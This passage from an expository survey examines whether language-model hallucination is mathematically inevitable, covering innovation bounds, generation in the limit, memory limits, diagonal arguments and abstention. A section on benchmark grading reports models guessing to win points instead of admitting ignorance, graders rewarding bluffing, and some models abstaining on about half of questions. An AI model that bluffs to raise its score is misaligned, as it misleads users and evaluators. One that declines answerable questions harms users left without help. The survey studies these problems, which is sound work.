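A model could state the probability in words. Kalai and colleagues consider this and object that it can produce unnatural sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." It also conflicts with their own notion of calibration. Generative calibration requires the model's statements to occur about as often as they do in the training text, and hardly any text contains sentences of that kind. If the training text was written by people who knew the birthdays and stated them, a model that reported its ignorance would count as miscalibrated.

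In the theorem, "calibrated" means that a model reproduces the frequencies of its training text, not that it is honest about what it knows. A weather forecaster with no information can say so and remain calibrated, whereas a base model with no information about a birthday has to imitate writers who knew it, and can match how often they state dates only by making them up. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that it is not, because models can abstain. Later work on "innovation", the production of statements absent from the training data, examines whether giving up calibration avoids the problem.

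## The view that giving up calibration does not remove the problem

Kalai and Vempala's bound subtracts a model's miscalibration from the singleton rate, so it doesn't rule out a badly miscalibrated model that makes no false statements. A model that only repeats its training data avoids them, but four arguments that don't assume calibration suggest that this is hard for a more useful model. They concern statements missing from the data, the limits of learning from true examples, the size of a model's memory, and the limits of computation.

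### Statements outside the training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep Kalai and Vempala's framework but replace calibration with a simpler property. A model innovates if it gives any probability to a statement that is absent from its training data. Its innovation rate is the total probability it gives to such statements. They prove a chain of implications:

calibration and some missing mass ⇒ innovation ⇒ hallucination ⇒ innovation.

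The first step holds because a calibrated model gives some probability to every statement the source can produce, including those missing from the training data. The last step holds because the framework assumes the training data contain no errors, so a false statement never appears in them.

The middle step holds only with high probability. It uses two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, sparsity (at most K statements are true, a tiny share of all plausible ones) and regular facts (every unseen statement has the same chance q of being true). It doesn't need the other half of their regularity assumption, that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies.

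If there are U unseen statements, the expected number of true ones is qU. This cannot exceed K, so q is at most K/U. A model that innovates gives some probability to at least one unseen statement, and that statement is false with probability at least 1 − K/U.

By this standard a model hallucinates even if it would write a false statement once in a billion attempts, so the rate matters more than the bare fact. Das and Srivastava prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

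hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU)).

Suppose there are 1,000 true statements and a billion unseen statements, and a model writes something new 10% of the time. At 99% confidence, the factor in brackets is 0.9999, so nearly everything new that the model writes is false.

This bound gives no information once δ is as small as K/U. A second bound covers that range. With probability at least 1 − K/U, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. The proof covers two ways a model could distribute probability over unseen statements. If the model spreads the probability thinly, there are too few true statements for all of it to fall on them. If it puts a large share on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false. In the example, the hallucination rate is at least about 0.01%, with only a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails.

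Neither bound depends on the number of training documents, n. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala subtracted K(n + 1)/(δU), which in the example reaches 1 at about 10,000 documents, so their bound left open the possibility that a large enough collection of text could end hallucination. More text reduces the missing mass, so a model can cover more of the source without innovating. But it doesn't make the remaining unseen statements easier to tell apart, and a model that innovates at a given rate will still hallucinate at almost that rate.

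Giving up calibration can lower the hallucination rate, but only a model that writes nothing new reaches zero. For example, a model that puts 1% of its probability on new statements will make fewer errors than a calibrated one that puts 20% there.

In this framework, a "fact" is anything the source of the training text can produce. A model trained on a sample of Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, but not if it produces a mistake that Wikipedia contains. The regular-facts assumption is as hard to satisfy here as in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. Das and Srivastava allow some variation by letting an unseen statement's chance of being true reach r times the average, which replaces K/U with rK/U. But if some unseen statements were as likely to be true as false, rK/U would be at least one half and the guarantee would be weak.

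Das and Srivastava tested the link on simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. They counted a text as a hallucination if a judge decided it could not pass as a review. The judges were one human and four language models, and for each of them the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. The simple models often write garbled text when they are not copying, so the result is weak evidence about modern systems. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for those systems. They also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

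### Generating valid statements without knowing the rule

The regular-facts assumption rules out any pattern that a learner could use to generalize beyond its data. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a learner that has patterns to find. A "language" in their model is any infinite set of valid strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. Later papers also use a language to represent the set of true statements.

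An opponent secretly picks one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. The opponent chooses the order but must eventually reveal every string. After each string, the learner must try to produce a new one from the same language, and it gets no feedback. The learner "generates in the limit" if, after some finite point, every string it produces is in the language and has not yet been revealed.

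Suppose every candidate is an endless sequence of whole numbers with a constant step, such as 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on. The learner has seen 4 and 10. The step must divide 6, so 16, 22 and 28 are all valid, and the learner can keep adding 6 forever without an error. It doesn't know whether 7 is valid, and it never has to work out which sequence the opponent chose.

Naming the right language is much harder. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that it is impossible in general, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly when it is possible. For example, suppose some candidate sequences have a first number and others extend forever in both directions. The opponent can keep waiting until the learner guesses that the sequence starts at the lowest number revealed so far, then reveal a lower one, so the learner will be wrong infinitely often.

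Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation, by contrast, is possible for every list whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t, their method looks at the first t candidates and discards those that lack a string the learner has seen. Of the rest, it keeps each candidate that lies entirely inside all the earlier surviving ones, so the kept candidates are nested. The true language is eventually kept permanently, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of it will at some point lack a string the learner has seen. From then on, the innermost candidate is either the true language or a part of it, so every string in it is valid.

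This positive result shows that false outputs can stop completely without calibration or any assumption about probabilities. But the learner cannot tell when it has reached that point, and the innermost candidate may keep shrinking, so the learner's outputs may end up covering only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether another method could avoid this loss.

### The price of covering everything

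Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) showed in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most interesting collections of candidate languages, no generator in a very broad class can have both consistency and breadth. They call a generator consistent if, given enough training data, it produces only valid new strings, and say it has breadth if it can produce all of them. Their training strings are sampled at random, which is closer to practice than having an opponent choose them. The result holds for any collection in which no algorithm can identify the right language.

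The proof shows that a generator able to produce exactly the valid strings could be used to name the language. One could go through all strings, check whether the generator can produce each, and compare the results with the candidates on the list. Every wrong candidate would eventually disagree with the generator on some string, so the first candidate that never disagreed would be the true language. This would contradict Gold's and Angluin's results, which Kalavasis and colleagues extended to random samples. The argument needs a way to decide whether a generator can produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that one exists for any system that writes one token at a time, including today's language models.

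The same impossibility holds for generators that may omit any finite number of valid strings, provided that they eventually stop changing. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) sets a still weaker requirement. At some point the examples stop and the generator continues without them. It may then write a finite number of invalid strings, but every valid string must appear in either the examples or its output. The paper presents a collection of simple languages for which no algorithm can meet even this requirement. It also shows exactly which collections allow an algorithm to meet it, and these include some in which no algorithm can identify the right language. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on the collection of candidate languages.

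Accepting more errors does not always increase coverage, and *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection of languages for which no amount of hallucination helps. However, Kalavasis and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Wei later designed an algorithm that eventually stops hallucinating and still covers a substantial fraction of the language.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe the trade-off in terms of a critical hallucination rate, below which a model's outputs must become drastically less varied. The main theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues concerns complete coverage with no errors. They did not prove that such a threshold exists, and they list the best trade-off at a given error rate as an open problem. Their theorem also sets a very high standard for breadth, because a generator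 that covered all true statements would have to state the birthdays of people its training data never mention.

The obstacle is a lack of information about what is false. If the learner also sees invalid strings, labelled as such, it can achieve both consistency and breadth whenever the candidates can be numbered. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which can mark some of a model's outputs as wrong. The theorem assumes much more feedback than any developer could supply, since the learner eventually needs a label for every string.

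### Truthful data that cannot settle the choice

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) requires much less than full coverage. The learner only has to choose between two finished models, one of which almost never states a falsehood. It can still fail, even though all the training data are true.

Suppose, for example, that a learner must choose between two models, one that writes only about history and one that writes only about geography, and its training text is entirely about chemistry. Either everything the first model writes is true and everything the second writes is false, or the reverse. The chemistry text doesn't show which, so whatever method the learner uses, in one of these two cases it will choose the wrong model at least half the time.

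Wu and colleagues call such a case "fairly pathological" because the data have no bearing on either model, so their theorem uses data that overlap with both. Statements are represented as points on a line from 0 to 1. One model draws points uniformly from the lower half, and the other draws uniformly from the upper half. In one possible world, every point in the lower half is true, but in the upper half only a large finite set of scattered points is true. In another possible world, the halves are swapped.

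In both worlds, half the training examples come from each half of the line. The finite set is so large that the sample almost never contains the same point twice, so the examples look evenly spread in either world and the learner cannot tell which world it is in. For any method and any fixed sample size, there is a world of this kind in which the learner picks the wrong model with probability above one third. That model's hallucination rate is 100%, because a point picked uniformly from half the line has zero probability of being in a finite set.

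A learner that isn't restricted to the two models can avoid hallucinating by reciting its training data. To produce anything new while rarely hallucinating, it needs prior knowledge about what the set of facts could look like. Wu and colleagues show that if this set belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension, the learner can keep its hallucination rate low while producing outputs as varied as its source's. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that sets in the class can divide in every possible way. In the worst case, the amount of data the learner needs grows with this dimension. The result therefore helps little with arbitrary facts. If any combination of birthdays is possible, for example, the dimension is at least the number of people.

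### A memory too small for the facts

The arguments so far are about facts that the learner hasn't seen or cannot infer. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) instead study a learner that sees every fact during training and may treat every other claim as false, so it only has to remember the facts. They prove that if its memory is too small, the best use of that memory is to accept some false claims as confidently as true ones. They released the paper in February 2026 and published it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

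Suppose there are 1,000 plausible claims and only three are true. There are about 166 million ways to choose three claims from 1,000, so recording exactly which three are true takes about 27.3 bits. A store of only 6 bits cannot record even one of the facts exactly, because picking out a single claim from 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

The store can still recognise all three facts if it is allowed to accept some false claims too. It can use a numbered list of random filters, drawn up in advance, each of which accepts a quarter of all claims. The chance that a given filter accepts all three facts is ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/64. One of the first 64 filters will therefore probably accept all three, and its number fits into 6 bits. With that filter, the store accepts every fact, along with about 249 of the 997 false claims.

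In general, accepting a share q of the false claims costs log₂(1/q) bits per fact, which is 2 bits for a quarter. Guo and Li prove that no method that accepts every fact can do better when there are many facts and they make up a tiny share of plausible claims. Each extra bit per fact halves the number of false claims accepted, but from a very high starting point. With 10,000 valid codes among all 13-digit numbers, the figures are:

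| Memory per valid code | Share of false codes accepted | False codes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 3.1% | 313 billion |
| 10 bits | 0.098% | 9.8 billion |
| 20 bits | 0.000095% | 9.5 million |
| about 31 bits | 0 | 0 |

The full theorem covers a learner that gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Let P be the distribution of scores on facts and Q the distribution on false claims. The memory needed per fact is the smallest value of

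KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

among the distributions that keep the errors within a chosen limit. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how sharply the scores on facts differ from those on false claims. For a filter that always accepts facts, it reduces to log₂(1/q).

When log loss measures the errors, the best solution for a learner with too little memory gives every fact the same high score and each false claim either that score or zero. No threshold can then separate the false claims that got the high score from the facts.

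If training gives facts and false codes equal total weight, the learner with 10 bits per code minimises log loss by giving accepted codes a score of 1/(1 + 1/1024), or 0.999. This score is calibrated for a test in which half the codes are valid and half are false. But if the learner accepts a 13-digit number picked at random, the chance that it is valid is about one in a million. The accepted false codes are confident errors on any such test, even though the learner saw every valid code.

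A learner can also save memory by rejecting some valid codes. If it rejects half of them and accepts one false code in 1,024, it needs about 4 bits per code instead of 10. A stricter threshold therefore reduces false acceptances only if the learner rejects more facts or uses more memory. Guo and Li show that the memory needed to eliminate false acceptances grows without limit as the number of plausible claims grows, unless the learner rejects everything.

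Guo and Li trained small neural networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Most false strings scored near zero, but some scored high enough to overlap with the true strings. The divergence between the scores of true and false strings was only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the errors the networks made. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 random codes or real book numbers (ISBNs). In those tests, the divergence was 14–22% above the minimum, and the model's earlier training did not measurably improve the trade-off.

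The argument is weakest for large commercial models, whose billions of parameters might seem to provide plenty of memory. Guo and Li reply that grammar, reasoning and other regular patterns use the same limited memory as rare facts and reduce training loss more. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. For people who appeared four times in training, a model with about 253 million parameters answered correctly only about 40% of the time, and a model with 7.2 million parameters made up almost all its answers. This makes a memory shortage plausible for rare facts but doesn't show how large it is in current systems.

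The theorem fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references because their capacity is limited. Guo and Li point out that letting a model look up titles in an external database would remove the shortage of capacity.

### Questions that defeat every computer program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), argue from the limits of computation. They adapt the diagonal argument that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models of some kind in order, number all possible questions, and write down how each model answers each question:

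| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Suppose the true answer to each question is the opposite of the answer on the diagonal, shown in bold. Then model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on down the list. The list can include every stage of every model's training, so further training doesn't help. If the construction returns to each model infinitely often, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

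Xu and colleagues' most general theorem covers any computable model, but it uses a different truth for each one. Suzuki and colleagues, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), strengthened this result by constructing a single truth on which every language model makes infinitely many errors. They think these errors can still be rare.

The argument assumes very little about the model, so we learn little from it about language models in particular. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, notes that classical results by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing already imply that any program forced to answer every yes-or-no question in a sufficiently rich field will sometimes be wrong. One example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. The limit applies equally to neural networks,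 hand-written rules and any mixture of the two. If the program is allowed to abstain, the limit is instead on how many questions it can be sure to answer correctly.

Imamura also stresses that a worst-case theorem of this kind does not estimate how often errors occur. Even an infinite set of errors can be a vanishing share of all questions. There are infinitely many square numbers, yet they make up only 0.1% of the whole numbers up to a million, and the share keeps falling as the range grows. The infinite version of the theorem therefore does not establish the stronger conclusion that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) draws from it, that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

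The diagonal argument also doesn't apply to the questions where hallucination is most familiar. A program can answer any finite list of questions with fixed answers by looking them up in a table, so computability doesn't prevent a model from getting everyone's birthday right. The argument also fails for some domains with infinitely many questions. Imamura gives the example of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can settle every question.

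### Ignorance, memory and computation

The four arguments attribute errors to different shortages, and so point to different remedies.

| Argument | What the learner lacks | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Evidence about unseen statements | Seeing those statements, or feedback on outputs |
| Learning from true examples | Information about what is false, or about the form the truth takes | Labelled false examples, or prior knowledge |
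| Limited memory | Room for facts it has already seen | More memory, or an external database |
| Diagonal argument | An algorithm that answers every question | Nothing for a program that must always answer |

The first two rows concern ignorance, and so epistemic uncertainty. They show that "more data" is too simple a remedy, because a few labelled errors would settle the important question where many more true sentences might not.

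Limited memory fits less neatly into the aleatoric and epistemic categories, because the information was in the training data and the learner lost it. The nearest category is model uncertainty, the inability to represent the right rule. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider this nearly negligible for large neural networks, but Guo and Li's theorem gives a reason to doubt that for arbitrary facts, where the "rule" is a long list with no pattern to shorten it. The diagonal argument does not concern uncertainty in the data, since it would apply even to a program with access to every document ever written.

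None of the four arguments requires randomness in the world, so they provide no evidence that aleatoric uncertainty forces a model to state falsehoods. Every statement in them is either true or false. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner and the diagonal argument don't use probability. In the other arguments, probability describes only how training examples are drawn, the learner's own choices or the absence of any pattern in the facts.

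## The view that hallucination can be avoided by declining to answer

Most of the arguments so far concern systems that must produce a statement. Some researchers conclude that a system need not hallucinate at all if it can abstain when it lacks an answer. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models".

### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

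"Why Language Models Hallucinate" supports the view that hallucination can be avoided by describing a system with a database of questions and correct answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. The system replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood as long as the database is right. It would make a poor chatbot, but it is a counterexample to the claim that every language model must hallucinate.

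The example also shows that avoiding errors doesn't require a large or highly capable model. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues add that a small model may more easily identify what it can't answer. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with a little ability has to estimate which of its answers are reliable.

An error-free system doesn't contradict the preprint's lower bound on error rates, because that bound subtracts miscalibration. Suppose that texts answering a question about a stranger's birthday give the date nine times in ten and otherwise say "I don't know", and that the date is missing from the training sample. The database system always says "I don't know". It gives this reply a probability of 1, compared with a frequency of 0.1 in the source text, so its miscalibration is 0.9. Used as a classifier, it wrongly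 rejects the true date, which makes up 45% of the test. The bound on its error rate is therefore

2 × 0.45 − 2/364 − 0.9 ≈ −0.005,

which allows an error rate of zero. A model that matched the frequencies in the text would abstain in only one reply out of ten. In the other nine it would name a date, almost always a wrong one.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence and write that models trained not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated". They mean calibration in the generative sense. A system can lack this kind of calibration and still be right every time it answers. Calibration of stated confidence doesn't guarantee correct answers either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it gives every answer a confidence of 0%.

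### What "inevitable" covers

In November 2026 Vempala, a co-author of the preprint and the *Nature* article, appeared to say the opposite. Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quotes him as saying, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset." He explained that a model may have to guess some answers until it has seen every piece of information in the world.

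Vempala's remark and the preprint's claim are about different systems. The preprint shows that an error-free system can exist if it can abstain and doesn't have to imitate its training text. Vempala was describing models calibrated to limited data, the kind pretraining tends to produce. His remark applies to a finished assistant only if the assistant keeps that calibration or something else leads it to guess.

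A model trained on limited data will inevitably be ignorant of some facts, but it will make false statements about them only if something also leads it to answer. In pretraining, the model learns to answer by imitating writers who knew the facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that in later stages, models answer without knowing mainly because of how developers grade them.

### Why models still guess

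Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this grading, abstention is never the best response. The proof takes two lines:

1. An abstention scores 0, whatever the truth is.
2. One of a finite number of possible answers is right, so at least one of them has a positive chance of being right, and therefore a positive expected score.

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that guesses a random date for an unknown birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Over 10,000 such questions, it gains about 27 points, while a model that declines to answer gains none. Guessing has the higher expected score at any degree of uncertainty, including when a model searches the web and the search fails. But this does not prove that training will produce a model that always guesses when it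 is uncertain.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how this grading can affect a ranking. According to Kalai and colleagues, the older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

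In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards to find out how common such grading is. Together, the leaderboards used ten benchmarks, some of which appeared on two leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench | Partial credit in WildBench only |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, IFEval, BBH, MATH (hardest level), MuSR | None |
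| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks grade responses as right or wrong and give abstentions no credit. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an answer containing an invented fact. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long, wrong answers and so further reward bluffing.

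The survey is good evidence of what prominent benchmarks rewarded in mid-2025, but it doesn't measure how strongly those benchmarks influence models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly based on benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models under different grading schemes. As a remedy, they propose that existing benchmarks state in each question how they score errors and abstentions.

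Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better incentives cannot solve hallucination. In their view a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, only continues patterns in text and has no internal means of telling whether a statement is grounded in fact. Rewarding abstention would therefore teach it to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. They propose an external checker, the "Licensing Oracle", that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails the check. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

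That result is less of a challenge to Kalai and colleagues than it seems. The checker works much like their database and is reliable because it approves only claims that its stored facts support. Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument also holds only if a model's probabilities are useless as a guide to its own errors. After pretraining, GPT-4 gave well-calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions, which is evidence against this, at least for that type of test.

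Differences between models also suggest that abstention can prevent errors without an external checker. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on entities from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave responses that matched the entity's description in 38.80% of cases. Llama hallucinated in 30.00% of cases and abstained in about 31%, while Gemma hallucinated in 58.67% and abstained in about 3%. If the two models contain similar amounts of knowledge, Llama's abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstention.

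Models can also abstain too often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the benchmark's questions. The benchmark paper recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that declines to answer tells the user where to find reliable information.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Abstention is one response to the diagonal argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Suzuki and colleagues offer another in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that errors on infinitely many questions are unavoidable, but prove that the probability of encountering one can be made as small as desired.

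For example, suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the rest is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users will get a wrong answer only about once in a million queries.

The theorem holds whatever the true answers are, even if no program could compute them. It has four conditions:

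- Each question has at least one acceptable answer, and the acceptable answers don't change over time.
- The training questions are independent random draws from the same source as the questions users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. (Suzuki and colleagues say it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable.)
- There are enough training data. To know in advance how much is enough, one also needs a limit on how often long questions occur.

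The proof uses a deliberately simple program called Rote Memorizer. It stores every training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when given the same question, and returns an empty reply to any other question.

To get an error rate below 1%, we can choose a length that fewer than 0.5% of users' questions exceed. The number of possible questions up to that length is finite, so a large enough sample will almost certainly contain all of them except some rare ones that together make up less than 0.5% of users' questions. The program can be wrong only on the long questions and these rare short ones, which together make up less than 1% of users' questions.

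Rote Memorizer closely resembles the database system of Kalai and colleagues but is scored differently. Suzuki and colleagues count an empty reply as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. The program therefore reaches a low error rate only by storing answers to nearly everything users ask. If an empty reply counted as an abstention, it would never hallucinate, however little data it had.

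The theorem can require an enormous amount of data because the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion strings of ten characters. Most are gibberish, but the theorem assumes nothing about grammar or meaning, so it cannot exclude them.

Suzuki and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth without further assumptions. If the training set is below a certain size, which can be huge, every training method fails for some combination of true answers and question frequencies, meaning it has at least a one-in-three chance of producing a model that hallucinates on a quarter or more of queries. They conclude that real language models need to exploit the structure of natural language, and that hallucinations in practice result from shortcomings in the data or the algorithm, not from the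 limit described by the diagonal argument. Their theorem is a strong reply to that argument, but it doesn't show how to avoid hallucination when data is missing.

### Questions on which no algorithm can abstain correctly

A system that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but it is useless. Ideally, a system would abstain only when no right answer is available. In a note from April 2026, Imamura shows that, for some families of questions, no algorithm can do this.

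The example, from mathematical logic, uses a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic with addition and multiplication. The axioms prove some sentences and refute others. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there are also sentences they neither prove nor refute. An ideal program would reply "yes" to every provable sentence, "no" to every refutable one and "I don't know" to the rest.

No such program exists if it must always finish and reply. The provable and refutable sentences are "computably inseparable", meaning no algorithm can divide all sentences into two groups with every provable sentence in one and every refutable sentence in the other. Logicians have known this since the 1950s, and Imamura's contribution is to apply it to abstention.

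The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an ideal program F exists. Gödel's method lets us write an arithmetical sentence G equivalent to "F does not reply 'yes' to G". Since F always finishes, the axioms can prove what it replies.

- If F replies "yes" to G, the axioms prove that it does, which refutes G. F should have replied "no".
- If F replies "no" or "I don't know", the axioms prove that it doesn't reply "yes", which proves G. F should have replied "yes".

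Either way F gives a wrong reply or abstains unnecessarily, so it isn't ideal after all.

A program could go through all possible proofs one by one until it found a proof or a refutation of a given sentence. It would eventually answer every provable or refutable sentence correctly, but it would run forever on sentences that are neither. If it abstained after a time limit, it would also abstain on sentences whose proofs or refutations take longer to find. A longer limit would reduce these unnecessary abstentions, but no fixed limit would eliminate them.

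Like the diagonal argument, Imamura's theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't apply to a finite collection of facts such as birthdays. A database can abstain exactly when it has no entry for a person, so limits of computation don't explain why a chatbot invents a birthday.

### Removing errors or changing the task

One could object that abstention replaces the task with an easier one rather than solving the problem of hallucination. The diagonal argument is about systems that must answer, and it still holds for them even if other systems may decline. Whether "I don't know" counts as an error also depends on the definition. Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response, whereas Suzuki and colleagues count it as a hallucination unless it is one of the acceptable answers to that question. Declining to answer also leaves users without the information they need, such as a stranger's birthday.

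The reply to this objection is that giving no answer and giving a false one are different failures. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that "I don't know" differs from the true answer but should not simply count as a wrong one. An invented birthday may give the user a false belief, whereas a user who gets no answer can still look elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

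If a hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact, a system can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Missing data therefore don't by themselves force a system to hallucinate. Instead, they reduce its coverage, the share of questions it answers. The objection that a system with very low coverage has little practical value is correct, but low coverage doesn't make the system's statements false.

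A system can also express uncertainty without declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking the user a question. A model that knows only the season of a birthday can say "sometime in autumn", which is true and useful. If an outcome is random but the model knows the odds, answering only "I don't know" may withhold knowledge.

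## The view that the two kinds of uncertainty have no fixed boundary

The arguments so far have treated a missing birthday as a case of ignorance and a coin toss as a case of randomness. Some researchers think an uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to what the modeller holds fixed, such as the inputs, the type of model and the available data, so neither label describes the birthday or the coin itself. If they are right, the claim that indeterminacy makes errors unavoidable is incomplete without a list of what is held fixed.

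### A label that belongs to a model

Engineers reached this conclusion before it became common in machine learning. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not. They write, in a passage that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", and that an uncertainty can be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another.

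The uncertainty in a coin toss can be classed as either aleatoric or epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis. Most people stop before measuring the coin's spin and treat the remaining uncertainty as chance.

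This view may not hold for some uncertainty in physics. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that the aleatoric category combines two kinds of uncertainty, one that is irreducible only within a chosen model and one that is built into the underlying theory. Radioactive decay is an example of the second kind, because in standard quantum theory no extra measurement would predict when a particular atom will decay. Little of the uncertainty in a language model's training text is of this kind.

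Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that the label matters for planning further study and also affects the risks that engineers calculate, because uncertainty about a common factor links events that would otherwise be independent. Suppose each of two cables has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 1%. But if the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the whole batch is defective and bound to fail, and that otherwise it is sound, the probability that both fail is 10%.

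### How an extra input turns noise into ignorance

House prices show how the choice of inputs moves the boundary. Suppose a learner predicts prices in a town from a random sample of 100 past sales, and the records leave out floor area. Differences in floor area give prices a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of €60,000, and everything else contributes an independent €20,000. The total is

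√(60,000² + 20,000²) ≈ €63,000.

More records of the same sort would not reduce this spread, so it is aleatoric. The epistemic part is the likely error in the learner's estimate of the average price, about €63,000/√100, or €6,300.

If the records include floor area, the aleatoric part falls to €20,000, but the learner has to estimate a separate average for each size of house. With only four sales of a given size, the likely error of that average is 20,000/√4, or €10,000. Adding floor area therefore removes some of the noise but increases the epistemic uncertainty about the averages.

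| What the learner has | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|
| No floor areas | €63,000 | €6,300 |
| Floor areas, with each size treated separately | €20,000 | €10,000 |
| Floor areas, and the correct assumption that price follows a straight line | €20,000 | about €2,800 |

The houses are the same in every row. From the first row to the second, extra inputs reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty, because a more detailed model needs more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this as the general pattern. The third row is an exception because a learner that knows the form of the relationship can use all 100 sales to estimate it.

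*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a model that uses price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, and adding their location would explain much of the difference.

### Definitions that contradict one another

If the label "aleatoric" or "epistemic" depends on the setting, researchers who don't state the setting can easily disagree. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven approaches to defining one or both kinds of uncertainty and shows that some contradict each other.

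One conflict arises when a model is too simple. Suppose that y is always exactly x², that x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and that the learner can only fit straight lines. The best fit is the flat line y = 2/3. It misses by 1/3 when x is −1 or 1 and by 2/3 when x is 0, however much data the learner collects.

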